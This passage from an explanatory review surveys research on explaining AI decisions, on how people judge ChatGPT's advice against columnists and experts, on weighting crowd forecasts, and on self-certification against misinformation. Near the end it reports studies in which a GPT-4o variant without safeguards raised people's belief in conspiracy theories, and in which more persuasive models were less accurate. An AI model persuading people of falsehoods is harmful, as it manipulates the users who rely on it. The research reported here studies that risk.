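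Baron would give applicants both this list and ordinary counterfactuals. The list would help Evan understand the decision and judge whether to contest it. The counterfactuals would give him practical advice, which a list of causes may not do because some inputs affect the decision only at values he could never reach.

Baron accepts that nobody has yet shown the proposed search to be practical. A model with six inputs has 63 possible groups to test, and one with 20 has more than a million, each with many combinations of values. The definition of a part of a cause also seems too loose, because it includes any input that does nothing alone but belongs to a group that can reverse the decision. Changing Evan's income is enough to reverse his decision, so a group made up of his income and an input that the model ignores can reverse it too, and the ignored input would count as part of a cause. Baron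 could fix this by counting only groups in which every member is needed.

A harder problem is that the list does not show how much each cause mattered. The model that rejected Evan adds up weighted inputs to get a score, so almost any input could reverse the decision if it could vary enough. The list might therefore be long and mix important causes with trivial ones.

The Australian Research Council awarded A$573,060 to develop this approach, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent Discovery Grant Winners*, which lists eight colleagues working on it with Baron. The grant summary repeats the criticism that counterfactual explanations fail to provide causal understanding. In 2023, Baron concluded more mildly that they always provide some causal information but may not provide all of it.

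Baron, Howe and Sonenberg plan to show people counterfactual and interventionist explanations in online surveys, as part of their related project with the University of Melbourne's data analysts. Participants will rate how helpful, trustworthy, informative and understandable the AI outputs are. The university lists no results yet for the council's project.

The trustworthiness ratings will measure trust, but not whether people rely on the AI when they should or whether they understand it. Baron distinguishes between feeling that one understands and really understanding, which includes being able to draw correct conclusions about similar cases. A rating of understandability mainly measures the feeling. To test real understanding, the researchers could show people a new applicant and ask them to predict the model's decision.

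## Advice from chatbots, expertise in crowds, and misinformation

In 2023, Howe studied how people judge chatbot advice that nobody can easily check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a relationship, for example, will probably never know how things would have gone otherwise, whereas a doctor who takes her software's advice about an X-ray may learn within days whether it was right.

### ChatGPT and the advice columnists

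Other researchers had found that people preferred chatbots' answers to medical questions over doctors'. But the doctors had written only about 50 words on average, and they were giving medical information rather than trying to comfort anyone. So Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with people who were trying to show empathy, in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*.

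The researchers picked ten well-known advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist, and drew five questions at random from each. The questions dated from November 2019 to June 2023. On 14 June 2023 they asked GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time, all 50 questions. They started a new session for each question, did not ask for empathy, and always kept the first reply. They also removed anything that revealed who had written an answer.

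For the first survey, they recruited 404 people online. Each participant read one question and both answers without knowing who wrote them, and about eight people judged each pair of answers. Participants chose which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. About three-quarters favoured ChatGPT, according to *Move over, agony aunt* (Howe, 2023), an article for the general public.

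The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of the answers and asked people to guess which. People were right 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. Finally, they imagined a dilemma of their own and said whether they would want a written answer from a human or a computer, and 77% wanted a human.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so people might have just liked longer answers. In a second survey of 401 new people, the researchers gave ChatGPT a word limit based on the length of each columnist's answer. This cut its average to 143 words, but people still preferred its answers on all five measures. They guessed the author correctly 49% of the time, and 85% wanted a human to answer their own questions.

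One question came from a marine biologist in California who studied dolphins. She had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains, and she didn't want a long-distance relationship. ChatGPT sympathised and suggested that the couple might find somewhere to meet halfway, perhaps a coastal town near mountains. The columnist asked what the hell she was talking about, told her to try six months of long distance, and added that the dolphins would agree. Readers might understandably find ChatGPT more empathetic, but columnists also write to entertain the thousands of readers who didn't ask the question, which put them at a disadvantage in this comparison.

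### Preference, trust and good advice

Howe's participants could prefer ChatGPT's answers and still want a human adviser without contradicting themselves, because preferring an answer is a judgment about one piece of text, while trust concerns its source. This is especially so since they did not know which answers were ChatGPT's. Wanting a human adviser also does not necessarily show distrust of AI. A person may believe that a chatbot would give better advice but still want another human to hear her problem. Howe suggested that people may see machines as incapable of empathy because machines cannot feel emotion.

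In an experiment reported in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants rated advisers as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI. The researchers found no evidence that this knowledge lowered their ratings of the advice.

Neither preference nor trust shows that advice is good. Nobody in Howe's surveys had the problem they read about, followed the advice or reported what happened next. Howe explained ChatGPT's success by comparing GPT-4 with an earlier model, GPT-3.5, which had done badly at social advice because it went straight to solving the problem and neglected the person's feelings. He thought GPT-4 had improved partly because it was trained on users' choices between several responses. If so, the surveys tested GPT-4 on something close to what it had been trained to do, and people should tend to prefer its advice whether or not the advice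 works.

Later studies give more reasons to doubt that people's ratings reflect the quality of advice. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* compares ChatGPT's answers with those of sleep specialists. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful, but professionals found the specialists' more helpful. Both groups thought ChatGPT was more empathetic. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people believed advice from a nurse somewhat more than advice from AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. Good medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive, so intuition is a poor way to recognise it.

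Howe did not recommend that ChatGPT replace therapists or other professional advisers. He pointed out that ChatGPT's own replies included warnings against this, and that chatbots had given potentially dangerous advice. He thought well-designed chatbots might one day supplement therapy, once developers had dealt with several problems.

### When people know the source

Howe and colleagues suspected that people might have been more willing to consult ChatGPT if they had known which answer it wrote. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested a similar idea at the Wharton business school in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. All 20 appeared after GPT-4's release, so Appiah's answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Howe's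 questions went back to 2019, so some of the columnists' replies could have been in that data.

The Wharton researchers divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. The second group saw both answers with their sources and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. The third group saw the same answers without the sources and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time.

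The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% suggests that people overcome their reluctance when they see how good the AI's advice is. But the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which answer was more useful, and the researchers acknowledge that this change may explain some of the drop. Howe's surveys switched between the same two sorts of question. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner because they answered the same question about the same texts. It indicates that naming the source reduced preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

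Even when the advice was shown without names, people chose the AI's only 54% of the time, a much smaller lead than in Howe's surveys. In a pilot study, laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, a lead that could have been due to chance. The Wharton researchers had given GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so the two answers were closer in style. Much of ChatGPT's lead over the columnists in 2023 may have come from its tone. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average".

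Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, isolated the effect of labelling advice as AI-written by showing 527 people the same paragraph of dating advice from ChatGPT. They told some people that another online worker had written it. On a seven-point scale, this group rated its quality at 5.74, compared with 5.41 among people who knew ChatGPT wrote it. The difference in perceived authenticity was larger, at 5.78 compared with 5.02, and people who knew ChatGPT wrote the advice were also less willing to recommend it. In a separate blind comparison, people rated the paragraph higher than advice from ordinary online workers (6.02 compared with 4.98 for quality).

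These results agree with Howe's, though they rest on one paragraph about one problem. Osborne and Bailey also asked whether people would recommend the advice, not whether they took it, so the results do not measure reliance.

Osborne and Bailey also asked people whether they would rather get advice on ten topics from a human or an AI. People preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, and slightly preferred AI for technology and software. Howe's 77% comes from a survey about social dilemmas, so it probably overstates people's reluctance to ask a chatbot about other topics.

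Beliefs about who wrote a piece of advice can influence professionals too. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but almost 94% preferred whichever piece they believed an expert had written. Nobody had told them who wrote each piece, so some may have liked an answer first and then assumed an expert wrote it.

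The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* offers a way to reconcile the findings. People tend to prefer human advice when making their own decisions, but show no significant preference for human work when evaluating content as bystanders. Howe's participants judged the answers as bystanders, then imagined asking for advice themselves.

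GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 2023 surveys don't show how well current chatbots give advice. People's attitudes may also have changed as they have got used to chatbots, and the Wharton researchers have said they are curious what a repeat of their experiments would show.

### Finding experts in a crowd

Howe's surveys let the majority decide which advice was better. This works badly when only a few people know enough to judge. If those people have a track record, researchers can give their opinions more weight, but often nobody has kept one. Howe worked on this problem with the economist Tom Wilkening and his own doctoral student Marcellin Martinie.

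Their solution uses meta-predictions, people's forecasts of what others will answer. People who know something unusual often know that most others don't know it. A physics teacher, for example, knows which false statements about waves sound right to most people.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask each person for the probability P that a statement is true, and for a forecast M of the average probability that others will give. The weight of person i is

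wᵢ = |Pᵢ − Mᵢ| / Σⱼ |Pⱼ − Mⱼ|

People who expect to differ most from the crowd therefore get the most weight. Suppose four people consider the statement "Sound waves and electromagnetic waves are examples of longitudinal waves", which is false. Three think it is 70% likely to be true and expect others to say 65%, a difference of 5 points each. The fourth, a physics teacher, thinks it is 10% likely and expects others to say 60%, a difference of 50 points. The simple average of their estimates is 55%, which wrongly makes the statement more likely true than false. The differences add up to 65, so the teacher gets a weight of 50/65 and each of the others gets 5/65. The weighted average is about 24%.

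The last step corrects for the fact that combined forecasts tend to be too cautious. A formula pushes the result away from 50%:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2.5, a value the researchers took from earlier work on forecasting, 24% becomes about 5%.

They tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements from American school lessons, using answers from 459 people. On a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast, the method scored more than six points higher than the simple average, whether or not they applied the same correction to the average. The advantage was about nine points on the hardest statements. On the easiest, where nearly everyone is an expert, the method did no better than the corrected average. It also gave no clear advantage on an existing set of basketball forecasts, perhaps because that crowd had no experts in it.

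One weakness of the method is that it gives more weight to people who expect others to disagree with them, and cranks expect this as much as experts do. If the statement about waves had been true and the fourth person had been a confident crank, the same calculation would have moved the crowd's answer from roughly even to confidently wrong. Martinie and colleagues prove only that experts get more weight on average, and their proof assumes, among other things, that everyone starts with the same background information. Conspiracy theorists often know that most people reject their views, so they could be a particular problem if the method were used to judge misinformation.

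A related method, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, has had mixed results. In one study in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, it did worse than simpler methods among self-described experts, but best among people who had scored well on a knowledge test.

### Certifying posts before sharing them

Howe has also used crowds to check news. In *Self-certification*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that lets people share a social media post only if they state that it is true. Other researchers had tried accuracy prompts, which remind people to think about whether a post is true. These reminders do not stop people who knowingly share false posts, perhaps to entertain others or gain followers, but self-certification would require those people to lie.

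The researchers measured sharing discernment, the percentage of true posts that people share minus the percentage of false posts they share. Someone who shares 80% of true posts and 20% of false ones scores 60 points. In three experiments, Americans used a simulated social media site and tried to gain followers. Every post they shared, true or false, earned them about 100 followers.

| Experiment | Intervention | Change in discernment, in points |
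|---|---|---|
| 1: war in Ukraine, 149 people | Accuracy prompt | +5 (could be chance) |
| | Self-certification | +17 |
| 2: US politics, 400 people | Fact-checks | +4 (could be chance) |
| | Self-certification | +7 |
| | Both | +29 |
| 3: US politics, 434 people | Accuracy prompt | −1 (could be chance) |
| | Media literacy training | +22 |
| | Self-certification with a crowd's verdict | +23 |

For the second experiment, the researchers chose political posts that people especially wanted to share. Self-certification alone had much less effect here, because people sincerely believed almost 40% of the false posts. Fact-checks cut this to about 20%, but people went on sharing posts they now knew were false. The two measures worked well together because people learned from the fact-checks which posts were false, and self-certification discouraged them from sharing those posts. The researchers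 saw no sign that people lied to get round the rule.

Experts cannot check every post, so the third experiment relied on a crowd instead. When someone tried to share a post that most earlier participants had thought false, a message told them so and asked whether they believed the post was accurate. This method worked as well as media literacy training and took less effort.

But the crowd in this experiment was unusually reliable. Its verdicts came from people in the second experiment, and the majority verdict was correct for every post. The researchers had told those people which news outlets were reliable, and every false post carried the name of an unreliable one. A real crowd would sometimes challenge true posts and let false ones through. Lying might also be more common on a real platform, where people want to impress friends and promote causes.

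Howe and colleagues argue that self-certification protects free speech because users decide for themselves what is true, so a government cannot silence critics by declaring their posts false. They accept that self-certification would also block people who want to share a false post as a warning, and suggest that platforms could allow this if the post is clearly labelled.

### Truth, falsehood and persuasive AI

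Howe's findings on what makes messages persuasive are more optimistic than much public discussion of misinformation. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), which Howe co-authored, reported four experiments with 4,607 people. Two used a game where the aim was to persuade others of a claim, and two used a game where the aim was to attract attention. In each pair, people wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-3.5 generated them in the other. The instructions were to use information the writer believed to be true, to use information the writer believed to be false, or to write without either constraint. Other people then rated the messages.

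Messages meant to be truthful were more persuasive, and people were more willing to share them. Setionago (2026) reported in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* that false messages often made readers believe the claim less. Messages persuaded people mainly by seeming true, but people shared them mainly for their positive emotion and social appeal. GPT-3.5's messages were more persuasive and more shareable than human-written ones.

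An earlier version of the paper, *Truth Wins*, concluded that truth wins in the marketplace of ideas. The published version more wisely claims only a "competitive edge". The experiments compared honest messages with deliberate lies, but many people who spread misinformation believe it, and the experiments would have counted a sincere mistake as truthful. They also left out repetition and the credibility of sources, both of which propagandists can exploit. A message can also mislead without containing anything false. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, found that selectively framed facts can be as persuasive as falsehoods.

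Newer models can also persuade people of falsehoods in conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version without the usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. This is compatible with Fay's finding that messages persuade by seeming true, since a chatbot that can make a false claim seem true removes most of the advantage true claims would otherwise have.

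Kobi Hackenburg's research on AI persuasion suggests the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), he and his colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people. The models persuaded largely by producing a lot of relevant information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of influence than Howe's surveys on advice because people acted on what the AI told them, but they don't show that the AI gave good advice.

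In an April 2025 article, Howe argued that disinformation harms democracy in more insidious ways than by swaying elections. According to the Information and Influence Lab page, he discussed in a podcast that October how disinformation can shift public opinion, and said that AI and sophisticated campaigns make it more important to stay informed, think critically and understand how persuasion works. These warnings do not conflict with *Truth over falsehood*, which deliberately excluded the algorithms and automated accounts that help false messages to spread. But his self-certification experiments suggest that critical thinking will not be enough, because participants believed almost two in five of the false political posts even after the researchers had told them which outlets were unreliable.
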